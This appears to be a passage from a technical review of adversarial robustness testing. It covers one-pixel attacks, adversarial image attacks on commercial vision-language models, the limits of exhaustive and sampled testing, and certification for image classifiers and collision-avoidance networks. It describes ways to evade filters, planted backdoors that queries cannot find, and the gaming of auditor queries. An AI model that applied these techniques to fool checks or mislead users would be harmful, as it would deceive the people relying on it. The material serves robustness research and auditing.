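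Vargas and Su then averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, of which 318 succeeded and 682 failed. The successful pixels were closer to the centre of the image on average, but the average size of the change in each layer was almost the same for both groups. So the spread explains how one pixel can influence the answer, but not why only some pixels change it. The direction of the change probably matters more than its size, because the last layer weights some internal values positively and others negatively. Two equally large changes can therefore have very different effects on the margin.

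They also tested how much the pixel's position matters. From 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they collected the successful attacks, 1,638 on the ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. For each attack, they moved the same colour change to a random pixel of the original image and, in a separate test, to one of the eight pixels next to the attacked pixel.

| Where they made the same change | LeNet | ResNet |
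|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| A neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Among images that already had a successful attack, attacking a neighbouring pixel succeeded about seven times as often as attacking a random one on LeNet and ten times as often on the ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields rather than single pixels.

This fits how convolutions work, since adjacent pixels fall under many of the same filter positions. However, about two-thirds of the changes to neighbouring pixels failed, so the exact position still matters. Each of a filter's nine places has its own weight, so moving a change by one pixel changes the weights that multiply it. Part of the gap could also arise because successful pixels tend to be near the centre, where the object usually is, while a random pixel often lands on background. Comparing each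 attacked pixel with others equally far from the centre would have separated the two explanations.

### Does the finding apply to current networks?

Almost all the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes from older convolutional networks and small images. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, of which only four used highly varied data. None measured whether vision transformers resist the attack better, although many current systems use them to process images.

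A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the patches in every layer. If the patches are 16×16 pixels, one pixel is only 1 of 256 in its patch, which might weaken its influence. But a change can reach every other patch in a single layer, whereas in VGG16 it spreads gradually. Morshed and colleagues rightly say that the lack of studies on this is not evidence either way. Yet their chart of vulnerable fields lists vision transformers among the reasons natural photographs are less at risk.

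The review is a useful overview of the field, but its figures need checking. It credits Su and colleagues with a success rate of 58.68% on LeNet, a network they did not attack. The number matches Vargas and Su's 2,934 successes in 5,000 images. The review lists AESOP as a defence, although the title of the AESOP paper describes an exhaustive search for one-pixel attacks. It attributes the lower success rate on ImageNet to larger and richer images, without mentioning that the search there was also less thorough.

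Much more recently, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used small changes spread over the whole image to attack commercial vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. They had only black-box access, so they designed the changes on public image networks, using a basic method that takes many small gradient steps. Each colour value could change by at most 8/255.

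Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities to produce 90 images, each meant to make a model mistake the person shown for one of the other nine. Four commercial models failed to name the person shown in 84 to 96% of cases, and named the intended person in 22 to 54%. They also altered eight photographs of historical events so that models would take them for "fake news". Six models called the events fake in 37.5 to 100% of their answers.

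White-box access makes attacks easier. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the image-processing part of four small open models, which held 1.6 to 18% of each model's weights. Changing each colour value by at most 0.05 altered the meaning of the models' descriptions in at least 93% of cases. Making a model describe a particular unrelated image was harder, with success rates from 2% to 41%. Another language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and it may have counted some differences in wording as changes in meaning.

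Newer models are not clearly harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 for attacks that aim at a chosen description. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack that did better than earlier ones on both open and closed models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), however, reports that two small GPT-5 models resisted attacks better than two small GPT-4.1 models. Those attacks were created using a different network, so the GPT-5 models may have done better only because they have less in common with that network.

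The whole-image results show that newer and larger models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. They don't show how these models respond to a single changed pixel, because an ℓ∞ ball with a limit of 8/255 excludes the large colour changes that one-pixel attacks typically make. Without testing the models, there is no good reason to assume that they are robust to one-pixel changes.

### Is a one-pixel change a realistic threat?

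Many people doubt that the one-pixel attack is dangerous. The altered pixel often has an obviously wrong colour, a simple filter can remove it, and an attacker rarely controls exactly one pixel of what a camera records. Morshed and colleagues largely agree, noting that sensor noise, compression and changes in lighting or angle can all disrupt a single-pixel change. They describe one physical test on traffic signs in which the attack succeeded 25% of the time.

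The objection is weaker when an attacker can edit the image file itself. Medical images are the most studied example. According to a review by Morshed and colleagues, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021) attacked an IBM classifier that detects dividing cells, a sign doctors use to grade cancer, in images of breast tissue. Changing one pixel lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.96 to 0.10, with a success rate of 91%. Making normal tissue look like dividing cells was harder. In different places, the review attributes the 91% to different studies with different numbers of images, so the figure is best treated as approximate. On another medical classifier, one-pixel changes lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%.

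Filters work well against ordinary one-pixel attacks. The review reports that a denoising method stopped 98.6% of them on CIFAR-10, and that a method for repairing images restored accuracy to 98.7%. Another method detected every attack on a set of breast tissue images but also raised false alarms. The review also gives a 12.5% attack success rate after heavy JPEG compression, but its text links this figure to the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel.

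A median filter is effective against a one-pixel attack because it replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in the surrounding 3×3 square. Suppose the eight neighbours of a pixel have brightness 90, 91, 92, 92, 93, 94, 95 and 96. If the attacker sets the pixel to 255, the filter changes it to 93, and if the attacker sets it to 0, the filter changes it to 92. In a smooth area like this, the attacker can achieve almost nothing by changing one pixel.

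At an edge, a one-pixel change can pass through a median filter intact. If four of the pixel's neighbours have brightness 20 and the other four have 200, the median is whatever value the attacker chooses between 20 and 200. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for such pixels by treating the filter and the network as one system, because differential evolution needs only the final probabilities. A filter's high success rate against attacks designed without it therefore doesn't show how well it would work against this kind of search.

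Su and colleagues concede that filters can detect their attack, although filtering takes extra time and its effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear. They argue that the basic problem remains because the network itself still classifies two nearly identical images differently. On this view, the attack is mainly a way to find places where the network's answer depends on something that should not matter, whether or not anyone would exploit them.

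This is a good reply to the objection that the attack is pointless, but it doesn't show that the attack is a serious danger to a camera system that filters its images. Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that adversarial examples matter because people rely on an AI model's account of a picture and have no sign when that account doesn't match the picture. That argument depends on the change being hard to notice, so it supports concern about faint whole-image changes much more than about one bright pixel.

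## Counting the inputs an exhaustive test would need

The one-pixel attack failed on 387 AllConv images. A tester could settle whether any one-pixel change alters the network's label for these images by submitting every possible one-pixel alteration of each. Every altered image should get the same label as the original, so the tester knows the right answers in advance. The method needs only black-box access and works for any kind of network, so the only obstacle is the number of images.

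### The count for a pixel budget

Suppose an image has n pixels and each pixel can take v colours. To change exactly k pixels, the tester chooses which k to change and then gives each of them one of the v − 1 colours it does not already have. The number of altered images is

C(n, k) × (v − 1)ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n. A budget of k pixels also allows smaller changes, but these add almost nothing to the total.

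An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so changing one pixel can produce 784 × 255 = 199,920 different images. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with three values of 256 levels, so a pixel can take 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 colours. Changing one pixel can therefore produce 1,024 × 16,777,215 images, or about 1.7×10¹⁰. Changing two pixels can produce about 1.5×10²⁰, because there are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of pixels and each pair can take about 2.8×10¹⁴ combinations of new colours.

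The count for an ℓ∞ ball works differently, because every value may change. With a limit of 8/255, a colour value can move up or down by as many as eight steps or stay where it is, which gives 17 options. For all 3,072 values, the formula in *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives 17³⁰⁷² images. This is an upper bound, since a value close to 0 or 255 has fewer options. But every value has at least nine, so the ball contains at least 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹.

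The times below assume that the network processes one million images a second.

| Perturbation set | Number of images | Time for one original image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 199,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| MNIST, two pixels | 2.0×10¹⁰ | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST, three pixels | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 42 years |
| MNIST, five pixels | 2.6×10²⁴ | 83 billion years |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 1.7×10¹⁰ | 4.8 hours |
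| CIFAR-10, two pixels | 1.5×10²⁰ | 4.7 million years |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 | up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ | up to about 10³⁷⁶⁶ years |
| All images of CIFAR-10 size | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | about 10⁷³⁸⁵ years |

A million images a second is fast for an image classifier. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) reached almost exactly this rate on one processor core, but their network had only five inputs and seven layers of 100 units. At 10,000 images a second, the one-pixel test would take 20 seconds for an MNIST image and 20 days for a CIFAR-10 image.

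### Where enumeration stops being possible

A tester can enumerate every one-pixel variant of a small image. At the assumed speed, settling all 387 undecided images would take one machine 77 days, or a hundred machines less than a day. The whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take a hundred machines about 20 days. Even a 227×227 image, the size used against AlexNet, has only about 8.6×10¹¹ one-pixel variants, which one machine could test in ten days.

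Exhaustive testing is infeasible when two pixels of a colour image can change. The second pixel multiplies the count by more than eight billion, because the tester must combine every change to one pixel with every change to every other. In greyscale images, two pixels are still feasible because each has only 255 new values. Deng and colleagues point out that the number of positions alone becomes a problem, since there are about 2.4×10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image. Even if a tester could use ranges of values to check all the pixel values for one choice of positions in a single step, checking every choice at a million steps a second would take 28 days.

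Enumeration is also infeasible if every pixel can change even slightly. The smallest ℓ∞ ball for an 8-bit image lets each value change by one step, which nobody would notice, but it still contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. Limiting the size of the changes reduces the number of images much less than limiting how many values can change.

Almost all the CIFAR-10-size images counted in the last row of the table look like random noise and have no correct class. Even a tester who could run the network on all of them would have nothing to compare most of the answers with.

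### How much of the neighbourhood an attack visits

A full run of the one-pixel attack submits about 40,000 images to the network, or about one in every 430,000 images in the one-pixel neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image. For their targeted attacks on the original test set, Su and colleagues reduced the population to 300 and the generations to 50, so each run covered at most 15,000 images, fewer than one in a million of those in the neighbourhood.

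The search concentrates on promising pixels and colours, so these shares do not give its chance of missing an error. But it succeeds on 23 to 35% of images while visiting very little of the set, probably because errors come in clusters and landing anywhere in a cluster is enough. Exhaustive searches can check directly whether errors cluster.

### Published exhaustive searches

Morshed and colleagues list only two studies that searched one-pixel neighbourhoods exhaustively. The earlier one, *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues, 2018), used artificial images of a single straight line, a much simplified version of finding the angle of a surgical instrument. The networks had to classify whether the line's angle was between 0° and 40°. Every pixel was either on or off, so an 80×80-pixel image had only 6,400 one-pixel variants, and the largest collection, with 10,998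 images, had about 70 million.

Kügler and colleagues trained 75 small networks, each on every image that their method could generate at a given size and spacing of angles. Every network classified all of these images correctly, so no test on ordinary images could have found a fault. But the exhaustive search found one-pixel errors in every network. The errors occurred only when the line's angle was close to 0° or 40°, where the correct class changes. Most of the vulnerable pixels were away from the line, so changing them had not made the angle harder to read. Errors were also rarer in larger images.

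*AESOP* (2023) applied the same idea to real handwriting, trying all 256 brightness levels at each pixel of all 10,000 MNIST test images on three convolutional networks. This takes about two billion runs per network, or 33 minutes at a million runs a second. One network had an ordinary error rate of 0.22%, but changing one pixel could alter its answer on 2.16% of the images.

For the other 97.84%, the search proved that no one-pixel change to the 8-bit image alters the network's answer. The search compared each answer with the network's original answer, not the true label, so the network may have misclassified a few of those images from the start. Allowing for that, the network is correct and robust to one-pixel changes on between 97.6% and 97.8% of the test set.

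The successful changes came in clusters. About 95% of the vulnerable pixels lay next to another vulnerable pixel, and in 99% of cases at least five consecutive brightness levels worked. The researchers suggest that a change usually succeeds once the brightness passes some threshold. They used this pattern to build a faster search that tries only every tenth level and skips the edge of the image. On one network it found 99.1% of the attacks in about a tenth of the time.

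The faster search is a better attack, but its failure to find an adversarial image no longer proves that none exists. To draw conclusions about the skipped images, a tester would need to know how much the network's scores can change from one brightness level to the next.

### Stored values and continuous values

All these counts depend on the images having 8-bit values. If a colour value can be any real number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many altered images even when only one greyscale pixel changes.

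Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the true count is finite, but it can still be far too large to test. Networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1. Testing all of these values in an MNIST image, one pixel at a time, would take about ten days instead of 0.2 seconds. Changing any one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image would give about 1.2×10³⁰ possible inputs, which would take about 4×10¹⁶ years to test.

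A tester therefore has to know what happens to an image before it reaches the network. If the system reads an 8-bit file and passes its values to the network unchanged, enumerating the 8-bit values covers everything the network can receive. If the system first resizes the image, one pixel of the file can affect several of the network's inputs, and those inputs can take values that no 8-bit file contains. The tester should then alter the file and run the whole system, because testing 8-bit values at the network's inputs would miss some values it receives in use.

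### Controllers with a few rounded inputs

Rounding can also be a deliberate design choice that makes exhaustive testing possible. The main examples are aircraft collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xu, a system for drones, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations and stored the results in a table. Because the table takes up gigabytes, researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it.

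Jia and Rinard's networks had five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The table used 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, so there were 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table before it reaches the network, so the network always receives one of these 860,672 inputs.

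Running the network on all of them took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. The results are enough to check any rule about what advice the network must give in a particular situation. Jia and Rinard also checked one standard safety rule with ReluVal, a program that analyses a network's internal calculations. ReluVal took 0.6 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the larger one. With rounding, the rule applied to only 60 inputs, and checking them all took 0.002 seconds on either network.

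The comparison slightly favors enumeration, because ReluVal had the harder task of checking every real-valued input in the region. But a system with the rounding step does not need that stronger result. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a region of different advice between their sampled points, but such a region between the table values is harmless if the network never receives an input from it. Enumeration also runs the same software that the aircraft will use, so it avoids the small arithmetic errors that can make some verification programs give a wrong result.

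Rounding can make the advice jump when a measurement crosses the midpoint between two table values. Jia and Rinard accept this drawback because a table used this way still gave effective advice in earlier simulations.

Correct advice at each moment does not guarantee a safe flight either, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extended the rounding idea to whole encounters by rounding the positions and speeds of the aircraft and working backwards from collisions. The early networks failed this test.

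Enumerating a network's inputs can help repair its errors as well as find them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests two simplified collision avoidance systems. One gives turning advice and uses 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each. The other gives advice on climbing and descending and uses nine networks with 4,053,465 possible inputs each. At a million inputs a second, testing all 49 networks on every input would take less than 40 seconds.

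The networks gave the same advice as the original table on 99.65% of inputs for turning and 97.77% for climbing and descending. Christensen and colleagues stored the right advice for the remaining inputs in small extra tables, which the system checks before running the networks. Based on these percentages, the extra tables hold roughly 7,500 corrections for turning and 800,000 for climbing and descending. The combined system agrees with the original table on every possible input, and would still do so with a worse network, though the extra table would be larger.

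Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same data. This is harmless here, though normally a serious mistake, because there are no unseen inputs on which the network could do worse. The guarantee covers only the values in the table, and a real measurement gets the advice for the nearest value in the table. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2×10⁹ inputs for each part of the system, which would still take only 20 minutes to test at a million a second.

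This approach does not work for photographs. Rounding each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to one of two levels would ruin most pictures and still leave 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, possible images. The collision avoidance networks' inputs are easy to enumerate mainly because each network has only three to five of them.

### Text

Text is already discrete. Language models process it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and many real prompts are far longer.

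The number of small changes to a single 20-token prompt grows much as it does for pixels. There are about two million ways to replace one token, 1.9×10¹² ways to replace two and 1.1×10¹⁸ ways to replace three. At a million prompts a second, which is far too fast for a large language model, testing them would take two seconds, 22 days and 36,000 years. The tester also cannot assume that the right answer stays the same, as it does when one pixel changes in a picture of a cat, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a question.

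### Why faster computers do not solve the problem

If n values can vary and each has v options, an exhaustive test needs vⁿ inputs. Each additional value multiplies that number by v, so it grows exponentially with n. A faster computer only divides the testing time by a fixed factor.

If only some of the colour values may change within the same ℓ∞ ball of 8/255, a test running at a million images a second takes 23 days for 10 values, 13 months for 11 and 18 years for 12. Twelve values make up only four pixels. A computer a thousand times faster could cover two more values in the same time. If speeds doubled every year, testers would gain one value about every four years and would need more than 12,000 years to reach all 3,072.

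More computing power helps with cases that are only just out of reach. A million machines could cover the two-pixel neighbourhood of one CIFAR-10 image in under five years, but they would need about 27 billion years for three pixels. A quantum computer could in principle search N possibilities in about √N steps, but the full ℓ∞ ball would still take about 10¹⁸⁹⁰.

Testing fewer combinations is faster but no longer provides a proof. Wang and colleagues designed GreedyPixel as a practical substitute for brute force, which they call optimal but infeasible. In its basic form, the attack tries only the two largest permitted changes to each colour value, which makes eight combinations per pixel and 8,192 queries for one pass over a CIFAR-10 image.

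They argue that repeated passes approximate a search of all 2³⁰⁷² combinations of these extreme changes, but a thousand passes would test only about eight million of the roughly 10⁹²⁵ images. The ball also contains images with smaller changes. In 1,000 adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues made with AutoAttack, about 30% of the changes were smaller than the maximum.

Enumeration takes so long because it ignores how the network's outputs on different images are related. In the linear model described at the start, each value affects the margin separately, so one short calculation showed how far the margin could fall over an ℓ∞ ball of up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. Deep networks are harder to analyse, and Jia and Rinard note that exact methods for them can also take exponential time in the worst case. Many cases are much easier, though. On the small collision avoidance network, ReluVal took 0.6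 seconds to check a region containing infinitely many real-valued inputs.

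## What queries alone can establish

When a perturbation set is too large to enumerate, a tester can query the network on only part of it. Without further assumptions, black-box queries can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, however well they are chosen.

### One unqueried image

Suppose a deterministic test declares network A robust on an image after querying only part of the perturbation set. Let z be an altered image the test did not query, and let network B give the same output as A on every image except z, which B misclassifies. The test's first query is the same for both networks and returns the same output. Each later query depends only on earlier outputs, so the test gets the same outputs from B as from A and wrongly declares B robust. A deterministic test that is sound for every network must therefore query the whole perturbation set before it declares any network robust.

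It is easy to turn A into B. For 8-bit images, add a unit that computes

h(u) = max(0, 1 − 255 × Σ|uᵢ − zᵢ|)

where the sum runs over all 3,072 colour values. On z itself the sum is 0, so h is 1. Every other 8-bit image differs from z by at least 1/255 in some value, so h is 0. Adding a large multiple of h to the score of a wrong class gives network B, at a cost of about 6,000 extra units. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a unit, but a tester who sees only outputs cannot exclude it.

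Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, in general, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". The exception is querying every possible input, which requires a finite set of inputs.

Choosing the queries at random, or in response to earlier answers, does not remove the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a network whose failures are scattered at random over a share ε of all inputs, and whose other outputs give no hint of where they are. Each new query has a chance ε of hitting a failure, whatever the tester has learned so far, so m queries find one with a probability of at most mε. If one input in a million fails, a full 40,000-query run of the one-pixel attack has at most a 4% chance of finding a failure.

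Real networks are usually easier to attack than this. Their probabilities show when a failed attempt came close, and their errors tend to cluster. An attacker can exploit these regularities, but a tester who wants a proof cannot assume that every error follows them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain planted failures that are infeasible to find by querying, and that for some models even the weights do not reveal them.

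A tester who cannot query every input in the set can still conclude that failures are rare among randomly drawn inputs. To conclude that no input in the set fails, the tester has to assume something about the network, such as a limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes.

### What clean random samples show

Suppose a share p of the perturbation set is adversarial. The chance that n independent random samples include no adversarial perturbation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if a tester finds no adversarial perturbation in n samples, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that if p were higher than 3/n, a tester would find none in fewer than 5% of such tests.

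Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises the upper limit on the failure rate only to 6.9/n, where n is the number of samples. Halving that limit at the same confidence takes twice as many samples.

A million random samples from the one-pixel neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image, all classified correctly, put the failure rate below three in a million. But the neighbourhood has 17 billion images, so up to about 50,000 of them could still be adversarial, and an attacker would search for those. All 50,000 could lie at a single pixel, where they would make up about 0.3% of the possible colours. An attacker who tried random colours at that pixel would need about 330 attempts, on average, to find an error.

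Drawing more samples does not make sampling a practical substitute for enumeration. To bring the limit below one adversarial image, the tester would need about 51 billion clean samples, three times the size of the neighbourhood, because random draws repeat. A tester who avoids repeats must still check 95% of the neighbourhood to have a 95% chance of finding a lone adversarial image. Sampling can certify a randomised version of the network, but that is a different classifier from the one under test.

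The 3/n limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If one test image in 100,000 shows snow and the tester uses 10,000 images, there is a 90% chance that none of them shows snow. In that case, a car that always fails in snow gets the same results, and therefore the same estimated failure rate, as a car that never does. Srivastava's formula implies that, for a driver who always meets snow, any method of estimating the failure rate will be off by at least 23 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

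Even for small changes to a single image, the right distribution is usually unknown. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that the leading estimates of failure rates all assume it is known, and proposes learning a deliberately pessimistic distribution instead. The resulting failure rate is more cautious, but it still doesn't prove that no change will cause a failure.

### Estimating very small failure rates

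Plain sampling is also a poor way to measure a small rate. With n queries and a failure rate of p, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million queries, a figure *SCARCE* (2026) also gives. If the rate is far below 1/n, most runs of n queries find no failures, and a run that finds one greatly overestimates the rate. In experiments on networks with random weights, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) found that always guessing zero was more accurate than plain sampling at such low rates.

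Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a much older technique called multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs the network's scores as well as its answers. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Draw N altered images at random and compute their margins.
2. Keep the tenth of them with the lowest margins. The highest margin among these becomes the current limit.
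3. Copy the kept images at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the perturbation set or raises the margin above the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the limit would fall to zero or below, then count the share of images with a margin of zero or less.

Each full round narrows the set by a factor of ten. If the limit is still positive after six rounds, and 40% of the images then have a margin of zero or less, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million.

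Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 requirements for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It found a failure for all 172 requirements that exact verification had already shown could fail. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per requirement, missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per requirement, compared with three seconds for splitting. On a much larger image network with about two million weights, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure them.

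Splitting still requires many queries. The car experiment used 10,000 images with 1,000 steps each, or about ten million queries per round.

When the network has no failures, the rounds would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report the rate as effectively zero. In one MNIST experiment, the threshold was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 around an MNIST image contains at least 10¹¹⁰⁹ 8-bit images, so a failure rate below that threshold could still leave 10¹⁰⁰⁰ adversarial images.

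The estimate can also be wrong. The 3/n limit holds for any network, but splitting works well only if falling margins lead the random steps towards the failures. In network B, the margin gives no sign of the failure at z, so splitting would almost certainly miss it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an active adversary, because the closest adversarial example may then matter more than how common such examples are. They recommend it for failures that arise by chance, where a carmaker, for example, may have to decide whether a given failure rate is acceptable.

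Later methods also use levels. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists several such estimators for image classifiers. *SCARCE* learns from data how close an input is to causing a failure, which helps when there is no natural measure like the margin. A tester using it can also stop at an intermediate level and still report a valid one-sided limit on the failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Such rates matter for a widely used model because, at a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-billion output will appear about once a day.

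### What a limit on slope adds

The faster search in *AESOP* tested only every tenth brightness level of a pixel. A tester who knew how fast the margin can change could draw conclusions about the skipped levels. Suppose moving the pixel by one level never changes the margin by more than 0.02. Every skipped level is within five levels of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 0.10 lower than the tested level's. If all the tested levels have margins above 0.10, none of the skipped levels can fail.

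A function has Lipschitz constant K if its value never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Let the distance be the largest change in any single value, as in an ℓ∞ ball, and divide the perturbation set into boxes of width h. Every point in a box is within h/2 of its centre, so a single query at the centre certifies the whole box if

m(centre) > K × h/2

This covers all of the infinitely many real-valued inputs in the box. For the linear model with 3,072 weights of size 0.05, K is 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6. One query that returns a margin of 0.5 therefore certifies every ℓ∞ ball around that image with ε below 0.5/153.6, or about 0.0033. This is slightly less than 1/255, the ε at which the model was not robust.

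Deep networks usually need many boxes. With five boxes along each axis, a network with five inputs needs 5⁵ = 3,125 queries. A CIFAR-10 network whose 3,072 inputs can all vary needs 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷.

The one-pixel neighbourhood is much easier to check, because only three values vary. Five boxes per axis make 125 boxes for each pixel and 128,000 for the whole image, compared with 17 billion single-pixel colour settings. Two pixels would take about 8.2 billion queries, or 2.3 hours at a million a second, whereas testing every colour combination at that rate would take 4.7 million years. But five boxes per axis are enough only if the margin at the centre of every box is greater than K/10.

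The tester cannot learn K from queries, because the steepest change observed so far shows only that K is at least that large. Network B changes very sharply around z, but a tester who has not queried an image near z sees nothing unusual. Estimates of K from samples can therefore be too low, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Webb and colleagues note that one such method, published by Weng and colleagues in 2018, often gave a distance to the nearest adversarial example that was larger than the distance to one already known.

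The tester must therefore get K from the weights, or trust someone who has them to supply it. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) showed that most common kinds of layer have a Lipschitz constant, so the difficulty is finding one for the whole network that is small enough to be useful. The simplest method, which Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change. If each of eight layers can at most triple a change, K = 3⁸ = 6,561. To certify a box whose centre has a margin of 1, the tester would need h below about 0.0003. This is 13 times finer than the steps of an 8-bit image, so enumeration would take fewer queries.

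### Two verifiers that search a grid

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues built DLV, a tool that exhaustively searches a grid of altered inputs. DLV then repeats the search on the values inside the network, layer by layer, so it needs the weights. The search proves robustness only if the grid steps are "minimal", meaning that no change of class can occur between two neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues admit that computing minimal steps is impractical. For 8-bit images, steps of 1/255 would be small enough, but the search would then amount to enumeration. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later work used a Lipschitz constant to guarantee that the steps are minimal.

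In one of their own examples, a coarse grid missed a change of class. They trained a network with two inputs to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), they allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1 and tested nine points, the original and its eight neighbours one step away. The network gave all nine the same class, although part of the region belonged to the other class. The tool found a point of that other class only when it searched the values in the first hidden layer, which corresponded to different points in the input.

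For large networks, DLV searches only some of the internal values. On VGG16, with ImageNet pictures, Huang and colleagues let it change up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in one layer. It found an adversarial example for one street sign and none for another. The search that found none covered only the selected values and steps, so it does not certify the whole picture.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that uses grid search to test changes to a limited number of pixels. For every choice of t pixels, the tool tries a few values per pixel and records how far the correct class's confidence falls. If the classification never changes, the tool reports that the network withstands any change to t pixels and moves on to t + 1. The MNIST experiments used a grid step of 0.25, which gives four values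 per pixel, so one image takes 784 × 4 = 3,136 queries for one pixel and about 4.9 million for two. In the worst case, where t grows to include every pixel, the total is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, queries.

Ruan and colleagues prove that, for a single pixel, the lowest confidence on the grid is within K × 0.125 of the true minimum. The tester must subtract this amount from the lowest grid confidence to cover the values between grid points before deciding that the answer is safe. As they describe it, the tool checks only whether the answer changes at the grid point where the correct class's confidence falls furthest.

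This check can fail even on the grid. Suppose one change lowers "cat" from 60% to 30% and leaves every other class below 30%, while another lowers "cat" only to 40% but raises "dog" to 45%. The tool would report that the image is safe, because the first change lowers "cat" more and keeps the right answer. But the second change makes the network answer "dog". The method is still a fast attack that needed to change only 2.62 pixels on average on CIFAR-10, but its lower limits are not certificates unless the tester checks every grid point and allows for the error between them.

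### Outside auditors

An outside auditor who can only query an image classifier can prove that it fails on particular images, or estimate how often it fails on a chosen distribution. If there are too many possible perturbations to test them all, the auditor cannot certify local robustness unless the developer supplies something like a Lipschitz constant, which the auditor must take on trust.

Better statistics can reduce the auditor's work without changing this. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer runs most of the tests and the auditor checks a small part of the work. Ignoring constant factors, checking an average to within 1% takes the auditor about 100 evaluations and the developer about 10,000. The procedure verifies averages, so it gives no assurance about the worst image in a set.

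Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box access and documents about how the developer built and tested the system. White-box attacks can follow gradients directly, while many black-box attacks use many queries to estimate them. An auditor with white-box access can also test a network separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows which queries an auditor will use can change the system's answers to those queries without fixing the underlying problem.

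They also argue that understanding a network's internal computations can provide evidence that a failure does not exist, which queries alone can't do. They concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks this thoroughly, though proving local robustness does not require such an analysis.

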